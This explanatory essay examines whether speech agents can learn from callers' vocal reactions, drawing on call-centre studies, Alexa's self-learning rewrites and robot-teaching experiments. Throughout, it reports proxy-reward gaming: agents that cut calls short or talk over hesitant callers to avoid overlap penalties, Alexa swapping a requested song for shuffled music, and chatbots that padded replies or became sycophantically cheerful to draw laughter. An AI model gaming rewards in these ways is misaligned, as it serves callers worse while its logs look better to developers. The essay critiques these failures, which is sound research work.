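How people use silence depends on the individual as well as the language. *Real-TurnTurk* (2026), which introduces a collection of Turkish conversations, points out that silences reflect personal style and that a simple silence threshold can't reliably tell whether someone has finished speaking.

For some callers this error could happen on nearly every turn. A woman who stutters may get stuck on a sound for a second or more. If the agent treats 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of her turn, it will start talking while she is still trying to say the word. When she gets it out, the log will record a barge-in by her, although the agent interrupted her. And if long pauses lower the agent's score, it could raise the score by guessing the ends of her words, even though she would rather say them herself.

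Someone speaking a second language may need extra time to understand a question and put together an answer, so he may say "um" throughout a call he is happy with. When the agent gets something wrong, it may move on before he has worked out how to object in English. He may then stay silent, and a bad call would look smooth in the log.

An older woman with poor hearing might speak loudly throughout the call and talk over the agent because she didn't hear it start. A deaf man who phones through a sign-language interpreter will seem slow to answer everything, since the interpreter has to translate the agent's words and then his reply. These overlaps and delays aren't evidence of what the caller thinks of the agent.

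Power can affect people's reactions too. A tenant who phones about a possible eviction may listen politely to a long and useless answer because she is afraid of annoying the organisation that decides whether she keeps her home. Her landlord's solicitor might interrupt the same answer after four words. An agent trained on interruptions will therefore learn more about what solicitors dislike than about what tenants need.

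### Testing agents in other languages

An agent's mistakes can differ between languages and affect the data collected from users. Fukuda and colleagues measured how often full-duplex models began to speak when a user had finished, and how often they did so when the user had only paused and the model should have waited. The Japanese models they tested were worse at telling the two apart and gave lower-quality replies. These models differed in more than their language, so the test can't show that Japanese itself is harder.

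Whatever the reason for the model's failure, the agent may start talking when a Japanese user pauses to think, and the two will overlap if she continues her sentence. A developer who counts overlaps without checking who started them would then see a lot of apparent dissatisfaction from Japanese users, because the count would include both these overlaps and the ones that are normal in Japanese conversation.

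The question-answering test in the same benchmark also shows how hard it is to find suitable data. Fukuda and colleagues translated written English dialogues into Japanese and had a speech synthesiser read them. They created the interruptions by cutting off the agent's speech at a chosen moment and moving the user's next sentence forward. This is a sensible way to test whether a model stops when a user speaks. But no user decided to interrupt, so the test can't show when Japanese users would interrupt or what they would mean by it.

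Researchers have only begun to study this in languages other than English. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), a benchmark for French, leaves open the question of whether the language of a test changes how full-duplex models perform on it. *Real-TurnTurk* is meant to give Turkish its first collection of natural conversations with turn-taking annotated from the start. Without such recordings, a developer can't tell how much overlap is normal for Turkish speakers and may well use English figures instead.

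### Two equally satisfied groups

Suppose an agent serves two groups of callers equally well, and both groups are equally satisfied. Callers in the first group overlap with the agent on 30% of turns, and callers in the second on 10%. (These numbers are invented, but the gap is smaller than the one between Japanese and Lao answers.) If each overlap costs one point, the agent's average score per turn is

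$$-1\times 0.30=-0.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad -1\times 0.10=-0.1$$

The score makes the agent look three times as bad with the first group. Training on it could actually make the service worse for them. If the points add up over a call, the agent loses six points in a 20-turn call with someone in the first group and two with someone in the second. The agent could lose fewer points by ending calls early, and it would gain three times as much from hurrying callers in the first group.

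Preference pairs have the same problem. Suppose the developer pairs a reply heard by a caller from the first group with one heard by a caller from the second, and marks a reply as worse if only its caller overlapped with it. Only the first group's caller will overlap in $0.30\times 0.90=27\%$ of pairs, and only the second group's caller in $0.10\times 0.70=7\%$. The developer discards the rest as ties. Of the remaining pairs, 79% favour the reply that the second group heard, although the replies were equally good. If the two groups tend to ask about different things, or hear replies in different dialects, the model will learn to prefer the kind of reply the second group hears.

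The usual repair is to compare each caller with their own average:

$$r_t=-(o_t-\bar{o}_u)$$

Here $o_t$ is 1 if the caller overlaps on turn $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{o}_u$ is this caller's usual share of turns with an overlap. Both groups now average zero, so the agent no longer loses points for talking to people who overlap a lot.

Another speaker, a woman from the second group, has an accent the agent can't handle. The agent gets something wrong on every turn, and she overlaps on 30% of turns to correct it.

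| Caller | Service | Turns with overlap | Average score | Average score after the repair |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Often overlaps | Good | 30% | −0.3 | 0 |
| Seldom overlaps | Good | 10% | −0.1 | 0 |
| Seldom overlaps by habit | Always bad | 30% | −0.3 | 0 |

Because the repair treats her constant complaints as a habit, it can't distinguish her from the two satisfied callers. The original score couldn't distinguish her from the first caller either, but it did count her overlaps against the agent.

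The method works much better for someone who gets bad replies only some of the time. If half the replies to this woman were good, she would overlap on 30% of turns after bad replies and 10% after good ones, for an average of 20%. A bad reply would then score −0.1 on average and a good one +0.1. Training needs this difference, which disappears when every reply is bad. The agent could still learn if it happened to try a reply that worked for her, because she would then overlap less often than her average. But until then, the developer would have no reason, from her score, to look at her calls.

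Per-speaker averages are also unreliable for new callers. If turns are independent, someone who overlaps on 10% of turns has a 26% chance of doing so at least twice in the first ten, while someone who overlaps on 30% has a 15% chance of doing so no more than once. After a short call, the developer could easily conclude that the first caller overlaps more often than the second.

Using the average for everyone with the same language or accent would give a steadier figure. It would also reveal the woman's problem if the agent served other people with her accent well. But if the agent misunderstands all of them, the group's average includes the same signs of trouble, and correcting for that average removes them for the whole group.

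A safer baseline would include only turns where the developer has checked that the agent understood the caller. This woman would have no such turns, which would alert the developer to the problem. The developer can also compare groups on results that don't depend on how people talk, such as how many callers receive the item they ordered.

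## How well do recorded calls predict satisfaction?

Call centres record thousands of conversations and ask some callers afterwards how satisfied they were. Researchers can use these records to check whether overlaps, silences and tone of voice correlate with satisfaction, and whether they provide information about it that the words don't. Almost all of the callers were talking to human staff.

### What call centres measure

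Call-centre software often receives the customer and the employee on separate channels, so it can easily tell who was speaking. It can measure the customer's share of the talking, count overlaps and long silences, and log how often the employee put the customer on hold. A classifier may score the customer's tone, and a speech recogniser produces a transcript. Company records add information that isn't in the recording. A large US insurer, for example, combines transcripts with waiting times, customer profiles and policy details, according to *Predicting Self-Reported Customer Satisfaction of Interactions with a Corporate Call Center*.

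A model then learns which measurements correlate with a satisfaction label. In *Towards Real-Time Measurement of Customer Satisfaction Using Automatically Generated Call Transcripts*, Park and Gates (2009) used the survey scores of 115 people who had phoned a car company. Dissatisfied customers did more of the talking than satisfied ones and spoke slightly faster. Counting positive and negative words helped little, because nearly everyone used more positive words than negative ones. Specific words such as "lawyer" and "lemon" were more useful, because they came up mostly in dissatisfied customers' calls.

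After 11 neutral customers were excluded, 79 satisfied and 25 dissatisfied customers remained, so always guessing "satisfied" would have been right 76% of the time. The employees who took the calls had recorded their own guesses, which were right 87% of the time. The two best models were right 89% of the time, which is three more calls than the employees got right.

Timing contributed little to the predictions of satisfaction. One of the two best models did better without the measurements of pauses, talk share, speed and interruptions. Removing the words or the company's records generally worsened the predictions more. Those records included whether the company had offered compensation, such as a discount, which is part of the call's outcome. Park and Gates didn't measure pitch or loudness, so their results don't show whether tone predicts satisfaction.

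Call length may not predict satisfaction well either. Llimona, Luque and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of gender and call duration on customer satisfaction*, analysed calls to a large company in Latin America. Customers gave a score of one or two out of five after 17.5% of calls lasting up to five minutes and 17.3% of longer ones. But the comparison did not account for why people had called, and a call may be long because the agent solved a hard problem or because they mishandled an easy one.

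The Psychologist describes research in which people's satisfaction with how long a call took was more closely related to their satisfaction with the service than to the call's actual length.

### Adding sound to the transcript

In *The role of linguistic and prosodic cues*, Luque, Segura and colleagues (2017) directly tested what the sound of a call adds to its words in predicting satisfaction. They used 16,908 calls from Latin America and 710 from Spain, along with the customers' own survey scores. The table shows how often each model would rank a randomly chosen satisfied caller above a randomly chosen dissatisfied one. Guessing would score 0.5.

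| What the model used | Latin America | Spain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tone and timing | 0.610 | 0.580 |
| Word counts | 0.689 | 0.716 |
| Word counts, tone and timing | 0.701 | 0.731 |
| Neural network on short word sequences | 0.759 | 0.605 |
| Neural network with each word's pitch and loudness | 0.772 | 0.733 |

In the Latin American calls, the neural network ranked 13 more pairs in every thousand correctly when pitch and loudness were added. Replacing word counts with the neural network led to 70 more correct pairs per thousand, so making better use of the words helped about five times as much as adding sound.

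The transcripts were also poor, as the speech recogniser made about 39 errors per 100 words in a test on Spanish calls. Sound would probably add less with today's recognisers and language models. Many of the useful phrases were obvious, such as the Spanish for "I want to make a complaint".

Sound improved the network's predictions much more in Spain, perhaps because it had trained only on Latin American calls, which lacked the local phrases. But the Spanish test included only 24 dissatisfied callers, and predictions from simple word counts alone were nearly as good.

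Some of the improvement from adding sound may also have nothing to do with emotion. In Llimona and colleagues' data, 18% of men and 16% of women gave a low score. A model could therefore predict satisfaction slightly better by recognising a man's voice, without learning anything about the service he received. A four or five was given by 76.1% of callers whose employee was of their own gender and 76.4% of the others, which doesn't support Llimona and colleagues' conclusion that callers were happier with an employee of their own gender.

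In *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* (2023), Macary, Tahon and colleagues also found that most of the predictive accuracy came from the words. They used AlloSat, a collection of 303 French calls in which three annotators continuously rated the customer on a scale from frustration to satisfaction. Adding sound to the words had no clear benefit. Retraining one combined model from different random starting points gave concordances from 0.873 to 0.911, so a small gain could easily be luck. But AlloSat leaves out the employees' voices, so a model can't use overlaps or the time customers took to reply.

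In a study of calls in Italy, turn-taking predicted satisfaction better than words or prosody did. Chowdhury, Stepanov and Riccardi (2016), in *Predicting User Satisfaction from Turn-Taking in Spoken Conversations*, sorted 739 calls by whether the customer's last noticeable emotion was positive or negative, or neutral if there was none. On a measure that balances misses against false alarms, guessing scored 0.27, prosody 0.40, words 0.48 and turn-taking 0.61. Combining all three sets of features scored 0.54, which was lower than turn-taking alone. Competitive overlaps made a negative ending more likely and cooperative ones made a positive ending more likely, so counting all overlaps together would have hidden part of the pattern.

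This is the best result for vocal behaviour in any of these studies, but there are three reasons to discount it somewhat. Chowdhury (2017) explains in *Computational Modeling of Turn-Taking Dynamics in Spoken Conversations* that the turn-taking features included the purpose of each turn, such as greeting or apologising, which software inferred from the words. The test set had only 67 calls, so the lead over words amounts to about nine calls. The annotators who labelled the calls had also heard the same overlaps. If an annotator labelled a customer as angry because he kept competing for the turn, the model could "predict" that label from the same behaviour.

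None of these studies shows how much sound adds once the outcome is known. Park and Gates gave their models some information about the outcome but no pitch or loudness, and the others used sound without checking whether the customer's problem had been solved. I expect the gain from sound to shrink further once the outcome is included, because a customer whose internet still doesn't work is likely both to say so and to sound unhappy.

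### Who answers the survey?

In a typical call centre, at most 8% of callers answer the satisfaction survey. Manderscheid and Lee note in *Predicting Customer Satisfaction with Soft Labels for Ordinal Classification* that these tend to be people with strong feelings. In an invented example, 1,000 people call, of whom 100 are angry, 800 are content and 100 are delighted. If 30% of the angry and delighted callers answer but only 2.5% of the content ones do, the company gets 80 answers. Only 20 of these, or 25%, come from content callers, who make up 80% of all callers.

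A model trained on those answers mostly learns to tell very unhappy callers from very happy ones, which is easier than ranking ordinary calls. Researchers often make the task easier still by removing middling scores. Luque and colleagues excluded Latin American callers who gave a three, and in Spain they kept only scores of 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their models would probably do worse on the middling calls that make up most of an agent's work.

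A higher response rate doesn't necessarily make satisfaction scores more informative. The Latin American company phoned its customers back, and Llimona and colleagues had scores for 64% of calls. But 64% of those scores were fives, so a reward based on them would give most calls the same top score.

A customer's satisfaction score may reflect something other than the call. Park and Gates explain that companies often send the survey a couple of weeks after closing a case, which may have involved several calls and emails, though they used only cases with a single incoming call. One customer who was unhappy with the car company's help line explained, "I wouldn't have bought the car had I realized," a complaint the employee could not have fixed by speaking differently.

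A company's policy can decide the outcome of a call in advance. Ward and colleagues recorded mock calls in which callers tried to arrange a simple service, such as patching a flat tyre for no more than $10. In half of the calls, the person playing the merchant had instructions that ruled this out, such as to insist on a $60 package. If the caller then gave the merchant one out of five, a developer who used that score as a reward would be penalising the merchant for following instructions.

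### What annotators can't hear

Paid annotators can rate every turn of a recorded call, which solves the problem of missing answers. They also agree closely with each other if the instructions are good. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.94 between annotators who rated a spoken dialogue system's responses, and a lower correlation of 0.76 between their ratings and the users' own.

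The annotators' ratings accounted for 58% of the variation in users' ratings (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Some of the rest is probably noise, since people don't always rate the same experience the same way. But the user also knows things that the annotator doesn't, such as whether the answer was useful.

Models trained on different labels are hard to compare. Annotators rate a call using much the same evidence that the model receives, but customers answering a survey may report feelings they never expressed on the call. A model that predicts survey scores less accurately than another predicts annotators' ratings therefore isn't necessarily a worse model.

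### Which reply deserves the credit?

A survey score covers the whole call. If a caller gives one out of five after hearing 20 replies, a developer could assign the low score to all 20, although 19 of them may have been good. Over many calls, some of these errors average out, because a good reply that appears in a bad call by chance will also appear in good calls.

Some replies occur mostly in bad calls. Employees say "I'm sorry to hear that" when something has gone wrong, so apologies may correlate with low satisfaction scores even if they make callers feel better. An agent trained on those scores could learn to stop apologising.

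Several research groups have tried to estimate satisfaction turn by turn. Ando, Masumura and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical LSTMs with Joint Learning for Estimating Customer Satisfaction*, trained one network to rate each turn and another to rate the call from those ratings. Slides from NTT (2022) describe the same task, with human annotators labelling both the turns and the whole call, and give an example of a call that is positive overall despite a negative turn. *A Benchmark for Joint Dialogue Satisfaction, Emotion Recognition, and Emotion State Transition* (2026) also tests how well models predict changes in emotion in Chinese customer-service dialogues.

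Tracking a customer's mood through a call shows when it changed, which narrows the search for the cause but doesn't identify it. Ward and colleagues hope that predicting dissatisfaction from prosody at each moment could eventually provide a training signal for dialogue systems. Yet some of their model's false alarms came while callers were explaining what they needed. One caller, for example, described a tyre that was "flat because of a nail", a problem the merchant hadn't caused.

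Amazon Science's *Automatically assessing conversations with Alexa* describes a model that learns how much weight to give each turn when it estimates overall satisfaction. A turn's weight reflects how much it helps predict satisfaction, which can differ from how much it contributed to it. If a caller ends with "brilliant, thank you", that turn may get the most weight, even though the reply that solved the problem came five turns earlier.

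A developer can find out what a reply does by using it in a randomly chosen half of calls. This takes a lot of calls. Suppose 85% of callers are satisfied, and a better explanation of delivery times would raise that to 87%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of survey answers needed for each version is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.85\times0.15+0.87\times0.13\big]}{(0.87-0.85)^2}\approx 4{,}700$$

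If 8% of callers answer, that means about 59,000 calls with each explanation, to test a single change.

### Unprompted feedback at Amazon

The link is often easier to find with voice assistants because users react straight after a response. Verma and Murari, in *Interpreting Voice Assistant Interaction Quality From Unprompted User Feedback*, looked for such reactions in 30 days of voice assistant data. An angry "just play my music!" suggests the last response was wrong, and a contented "thanks!" suggests it was right. They considered only utterances within 60 seconds of the previous one.

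Each utterance already had sentiment scores from Kim, Levy and Liu's method in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, which uses both words and sound. People usually talk to an assistant in a fairly flat way, so a slightly negative score may mean nothing. Verma and Murari therefore looked for unusual scores instead of treating every positive score as praise and every negative one as a complaint. They used an algorithm called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts an utterance as unusual if it quickly ends up on its own.

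They then checked the results against human ratings of the assistant's responses. Precision for complaints was the share of supposed complaints that followed a response the raters also considered bad. Among the 18% of detected reactions to which the algorithm assigned the highest confidence, its precision was 72% higher than the simple method's for complaints and 27% higher for praise.

These are relative gains, and the paper doesn't give the starting figures. If the simple method had been right 40% of the time, a 72% improvement would raise that to 69%, and almost a third of the complaints would still be false alarms. The evaluation also didn't measure how many bad responses drew no complaint, so developers shouldn't assume that users who don't complain are satisfied.

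The results also don't show how much the sound of the speaker's voice contributed, because the sentiment scores combine it with the words. A transcript alone would probably be enough to identify a complaint like "just play my music!"

Verma and Murari also report that when complaints per thousand requests rose from day to day, use of the assistant tended to fall. For sports requests the correlation was −0.82. This is weaker evidence that the complaints matter than it looks, because the number of requests is both the measure of use and the number they divided the complaints by. If the assistant got 100 complaints every day regardless of use, the complaint rate would fall whenever people made more requests.

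### From human staff to machines

Much of what callers say, such as asking to make a complaint or discussing a refund, should indicate the same thing about their satisfaction whether they are speaking to a person or a machine. Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore (2017) studied 120 customer-service dialogues between people and computers, in which annotators had rated the quality of the interaction as it progressed. Their model's predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.53 in one application and 0.56 in another. This is a moderate success, but it again measures agreement with annotators.

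The vocal cues are less likely to transfer to speech agents. People may not bother to show a machine their annoyance, as Batliner and colleagues found, or they may answer it in one or two words, as the eye-clinic patients mostly did. In either case, there is little prosody to measure. An overlap that looks competitive may also come from a slow connection or an agent that failed to stop talking.

Measures of the employee's behavior may transfer least well to speech agents. Park and Gates counted phrases such as "I am happy to assist" as signs of a positive attitude. An employee who says this may be making more of an effort than one who doesn't, but a speech agent can say it in every call without any effort. A satisfaction model trained on human staff would therefore raise the agent's score for effort it hadn't made.

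The eye-clinic study by Michael and colleagues covered calls answered by AI, but it measured frustration, not dissatisfaction with the call. To test whether tone improves predictions of satisfaction, a developer could survey a random sample of the agent's callers and check whether each problem was solved. The developer could then compare a model that predicts satisfaction from the words and the outcome with one that also uses the sound. If the second is barely more accurate, there is little reason to include tone in the reward.

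## What happened when agents learned from users' vocal reactions?

Recorded calls can show which reactions go with satisfaction, but not how an agent will behave once it learns from those reactions. Amazon saw this on a very large scale with Alexa, although its system learned from what people said and when they gave up, not from how they sounded. Experiments that used tone of voice or laughter as a reward were much smaller, and their participants were mostly teaching, chatting or listening to jokes.

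### "Play maj and dragons"

When people asked for the band Imagine Dragons, Alexa sometimes transcribed the request as "play maj and dragons" and replied that it couldn't find the artist. Some users gave up, some asked for pop music instead, and others repeated the name more clearly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon used the successful repetitions to help other users. The system built a list of replacements rather than retraining the speech recogniser. The next time the recogniser produced "play maj and dragons", Alexa acted on "play imagine dragons".

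The system built the list from three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It put consecutive requests in the same session if they were no more than 45 seconds apart. It also converted each request into a structured form, such as "play music, album name: despicable me", so that different wordings of the same request could share statistics.

The system modeled each session as a path through a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. A path ended in failure if the user's last words were "stop" or something similar, or if the user left after Alexa had failed to handle the request. Every other path ended in success. The system discarded any "stop" in the middle of a session, so if a user said "stop" and then asked again successfully, the path went from the first request to the second and then to success.

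The system replaced a request $s$ with another request $t$ if

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)\,\sum_{n}P^{(n)}(t\mid s)\;>\;P(\text{success}\mid s)$$

Here $P^{(n)}(t\mid s)$ is the probability that a user who starts with $s$ is at $t$ after $n$ steps. Suppose a request succeeds 10% of the time, 60% of users rephrase it in the same way, and the rest give up. If the rephrasing succeeds 90% of the time, the path through it scores $0.60\times0.90=0.54$, which is higher than 0.10, so Alexa replaces the original request with the rephrasing.

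The score multiplies a rephrasing's success rate by the share of users who try it, so it doesn't predict how often the replacement will work. If everyone who made the first request wanted the same thing, the replacement should succeed about 90% of the time. Including the share of users makes the system ignore unusual rephrasings. For example, a rephrasing that always works but that only 5% of users try scores 0.05, which is lower than the original's score.

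Human annotators judged 5,679 of the replacements and found 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network that wrote its own replacements was accurate on 55.2% of the same requests. Amazon then tested the system on live traffic for more than two weeks and found over 30% fewer defects than with an Alexa that made no replacements. Three months after the release, replacements that had made things significantly better outnumbered those that had made them significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. This ratio counts each replacement once, however many people it affected, so it could understate the harm from a few bad replacements of very popular requests.

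### Settling for the wrong song

The system treats people who silently accept a bad answer as satisfied. In the example above, suppose that half of the people who rephrased had let the wrong song play. The original request would then appear to succeed 40% of the time. 30% of users would rephrase it, so the path through the rephrasing would score 0.27. Because that is below 40%, Alexa would keep playing the wrong song, although just as many people as before wanted a different one.

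People can also rephrase a request by asking for less. Suppose 25% of users repeat the song's name clearly and succeed 90% of the time, while 35% give up on the song and say "shuffle my songs", which succeeds 95% of the time. The clear repetition scores 0.23 and the shuffle scores 0.33, so Alexa would learn to shuffle people's music whenever they asked for that song.

Ponnusamy and colleagues found that "play swaggy playlist" was replaced with "shuffle my songs", and a request for Lil Wayne's album *Carter Five* with one for *Carter Four*. They suggest that such replacements can come from a period when the original request usually failed and people asked for something similar instead.

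Amazon had a separate check that blocked a replacement if it caused significantly more trouble than the original request. The check used a model to detect trouble from the user's words and Alexa's response. It should catch replacements that make people complain, but it has little to detect when someone puts up with the shuffled songs.

### Learning from its own corrections

Once Alexa started replacing requests, the replacements affected the logs it learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people who want the song "Team" by Lorde but whose request Alexa hears as "play theme". The system learns to replace "play theme" with "play team by lorde", and people get the right song. If the system ignores its own replacement when it next learns from the logs, "play theme" appears to succeed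 without help. The system then drops the replacement, the errors return, and it has to learn the same replacement again.

Treating each replacement as a step in the user's path causes a different error. Suppose Alexa correctly hears "play la da dee" but replaces it with "play lady". The path now runs from the first request to the second, as if the user had made the change. The original request then looks faulty, and the system may keep the bad replacement.

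The 2022 version compares two groups of people who made the same request, one whose request Alexa replaced and one whose request it left unchanged. It uses the comparison to estimate the probability that the replacement gives better results, and sets its confidence in the replacement accordingly. It lowers that confidence if users follow the replacement with a similar request, since they are probably still trying to get what they wanted.

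As Amazon retrained both versions on new feedback, the new one got better at choosing replacements while the old one got worse. In a live test of nearly six weeks in six languages, the new version reduced defects by 22.7% (in German) to 31.2% (in French) compared with the old one. It still has trouble with rare requests, for which there is little feedback. A popular replacement that suddenly starts failing is also hard to remove, because removing it may take as many complaints as there were earlier successes.

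A reward based on sighs would have the same problem. Suppose an agent learns to apologise before it announces a ten-day delivery, and callers stop sighing. The developer couldn't tell from the new logs whether the apology prevents the sighs or callers no longer mind the wait. To find out, the developer would have to leave the apology out of some calls, much as Amazon's newer system relies on requests that Alexa left alone.

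### What Alexa counts as feedback

Amazon later built a broader system around these replacements, which Liu, Guo and colleagues describe in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*. Their examples of feedback include barging in, saying "stop", rephrasing and turning up the volume. They read a barge-in as a possible sign that Alexa chose the wrong song, and long, uninterrupted listening as a sign of satisfaction. Both interpretations are reasonable for music, but someone who lets an album play may have left the room, and someone who turns up the volume may just be unable to hear it.

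A language model called RoBERTa predicts whether each of Alexa's responses was defective. Its input is the text of the user's requests and Alexa's responses, from two turns before the one being judged to two turns after, and the approximate time between them. It was trained first on millions of sessions and then on people's judgements of whether users were satisfied.

These predictions act as a reward when Alexa chooses between a user's original request, one or more replacements, and a question such as "Did you mean...?" The system keeps a running estimate of how often each option satisfies users. The estimate begins as if the option had succeeded once and failed once, so after eight real successes and two real failures it is 9 out of 12, or 75%. To choose, the system draws a random plausible success rate for each option and takes the option with the highest draw, so it sometimes picks an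 option with little data over the one with the highest estimate.

The model doesn't receive the sound of the user's voice, so it can't detect a sigh, and it receives an interruption only as words and a timestamp.

Baidu's DuerOS relied mostly on similar clues. Amazon has also scored the sound of people's voices, but Verma and Murari used those scores to evaluate the assistant, not to train it. Either company may use tone more than its published research shows. The Alexa system is a chain of separate components, so it is a poor guide to how companies train newer models that take in audio directly.

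### Teaching with "yes" and "no"

Robotics researchers have used tone more directly. In the 2007 paper *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, Kim and Scassellati had a humanoid robot called Nico adjust how it waved according to the prosody of a person's spoken feedback. The experiment showed that a machine could use tone as a reward, at least for one simple gesture.

People's feedback is harder to use when they teach a robot freely. Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, recorded people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down. Without any prompting, they spoke with intense emotion, but how they spoke also depended on how well the dinosaur had done before, and they often spoke before it had finished an action.

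Both habits conflict with ordinary reinforcement learning, which assumes that the same action in the same situation earns the same reward on average. If a teacher cheers a robot's first correct choice and calmly approves its tenth, a learning algorithm could rate the tenth choice lower. A caller might likewise accept an agent's first mistake politely and snap at an identical mistake five minutes later.

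Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) tested tone under tighter control in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*. In each of 14 pairs of people, one person taught a robot on a grid to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs. The other person actually controlled the robot, and could hear the teacher but couldn't see the nut, the squirrel or the bombs.

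Teachers could say only "yes" and "no". The researchers told them that the robot would listen to how they spoke, and asked them to talk as if to a two-year-old. These instructions probably made their speech more expressive than that of customers calling a shop.

For 13 of the 14 teachers, "no" was significantly louder than "yes". A speech recogniser can usually tell the two words apart without this cue, though it might help a system that has trouble doing so. Tone would be more useful if it showed how good or bad a move was, so that a very loud "no" meant a serious mistake and a quiet one a small detour.

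To test this, Knierim and colleagues calculated how much worse each move was than the best one available. They gave loudness a positive sign for "yes" and a negative sign for "no", and compared the result with the quality of the move. The two were significantly correlated for only three of the 14 teachers, and one of those correlations was in the wrong direction. Across the whole group there was no clear relationship (p = 0.23), and the results for pitch were no better.

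Even the two correlations in the expected direction don't show that loudness carried extra information. The positive and negative signs alone would produce a positive correlation if a teacher said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones at the same volume.

The researchers then used the recordings to train an algorithm called TAMER, which predicts a teacher's feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. One version learned from the words alone, and the other also used loudness, energy and pitch, measured relative to how the teacher sounded when reading a paragraph aloud. They tested only the four sessions with no gaps in the data. The version that also used these vocal features learned significantly more of the best moves in three sessions, but the difference across all four wasn't significant.

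This result is mildly encouraging, and the per-speaker baseline was a sensible precaution. But the algorithm learned from old recordings, so no teacher reacted to a robot that had learned from their tone. Teachers might, for example, shout more if they noticed that shouting worked.

Knierim and colleagues also ran a pilot with one person, who played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". In *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, a higher-pitched "yes" went with higher rewards in the game and a higher-pitched "no" with lower ones. The correlations in *Ms. Pac-Man* were weaker and not significant. They then trained agents on the person's play, with and without the recordings:

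| Game | Score without speech | Score with speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 414 | 663 |
| *Seaquest* | 679 | 704 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,235 | 1,781 |

Two of these gains are large, but the agents without speech also lacked the words "yes" and "no", so the scores don't show how much pitch contributed. Each score is the best of three training runs. The player was also commenting on their own game, which is quite different from reacting to an agent.

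### Laughter as the only reward

A robot comedian is a much easier case for a reward based on sound. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (2018), Weber, Ritschel and colleagues gave a small robot called Reeti a repertoire of 108 jokes of three kinds, 19 grimaces and 23 silly noises. The robot learned which kinds of joke and which combinations worked best for each listener.

The robot got no ratings. Software estimated the probability that the listener was smiling from video, and the probability that they were laughing from audio. The reward was the average of the two:

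$$R=\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{smile}}+\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{laughter}}$$

The bars mark each signal's average over time, starting at the punchline. If the average probability was 0.8 for smiling and 0.4 for laughter, the reward was 0.6. After trying each type of action once, the robot usually chose the one that seemed funniest, but 10% of the time it chose at random in case it had missed a better one.

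In a study with 24 people, the robot performed significantly better when it learned than when it didn't. People who had formed an opinion of the robot's humour seemed reluctant to change it, so a robot that begins with jokes its listener dislikes may lose some of the benefit of learning.

This success depended on conditions that a shop's agent wouldn't have. The researchers wanted laughter for its own sake, and they had marked the punchline of every joke in advance, so they knew when to look for a reaction. Half of the reward came from a camera, which a phone call doesn't provide.

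*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes another joke-telling robot, by Addo and Ahamed, whose listeners gave verdicts such as "very funny" and "not funny" after each joke. This feedback interrupts the show, but it removes the need to detect laughter and work out whether it was polite.

Laughter was a much worse reward signal for chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained text chatbots on people's reactions in earlier conversations. They rewarded laughter, counted as each "ha" a user typed, along with positive sentiment, longer conversations and asking questions. One model, trained without a penalty for drifting from its starting version, asked a question in every turn and made its replies as long as possible, including nonsense like "where did you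 say to me?"

The models with a drift penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. They drew more positive reactions from users than the starting version did, but users didn't rate the conversations any better. Laughter was extremely rare, which left little to learn from.

In a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues first checked which reactions went with users' upvotes and downvotes. Laughter passed this check. They then trained separate chatbots on different rewards, beginning from two different base models, and asked people to rate them on five scales. The totals in this table can range from 5 to 35:

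| Chatbot | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Trained on users' laughter | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| Trained on users' positive sentiment | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Trained on users' votes | 14.5 | 13.0 |

The gap between the laughter-trained chatbot and the original could be due to chance with the first base model, but it is too large for chance with the second. Although laughter was associated with good replies in the old conversations, a chatbot trained to get more of it was no better than the original and may have been much worse.

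Laughter may not be the main reason the chatbots trained on it scored below the originals. Chatbots trained on votes also scored lower, and Jaques and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had made the chatbots more repetitive, perhaps because there was too little data. They report that the laughter-trained chatbots became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others. People seem to type "haha" when someone is being nice to them, whether or not anything is funny.

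### Learning from the next message

Some recent methods for text don't assign each reaction a fixed score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) have the model infer what a user's next message implies about its last reply. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

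The method then shows the model the original question together with the objection, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its reply. Each token gets the score

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $o$ is the user's next message, $y_i$ is the token and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it. If the objection cuts the probability of adding "water is wet" after "YES" from 50% to 5%, the score is $\log 0.1\approx-2.3$, and training makes the addition less likely. A token that becomes more probable in hindsight gets a positive score. A penalty for the whole reply would have punished the correct "YES" as well.

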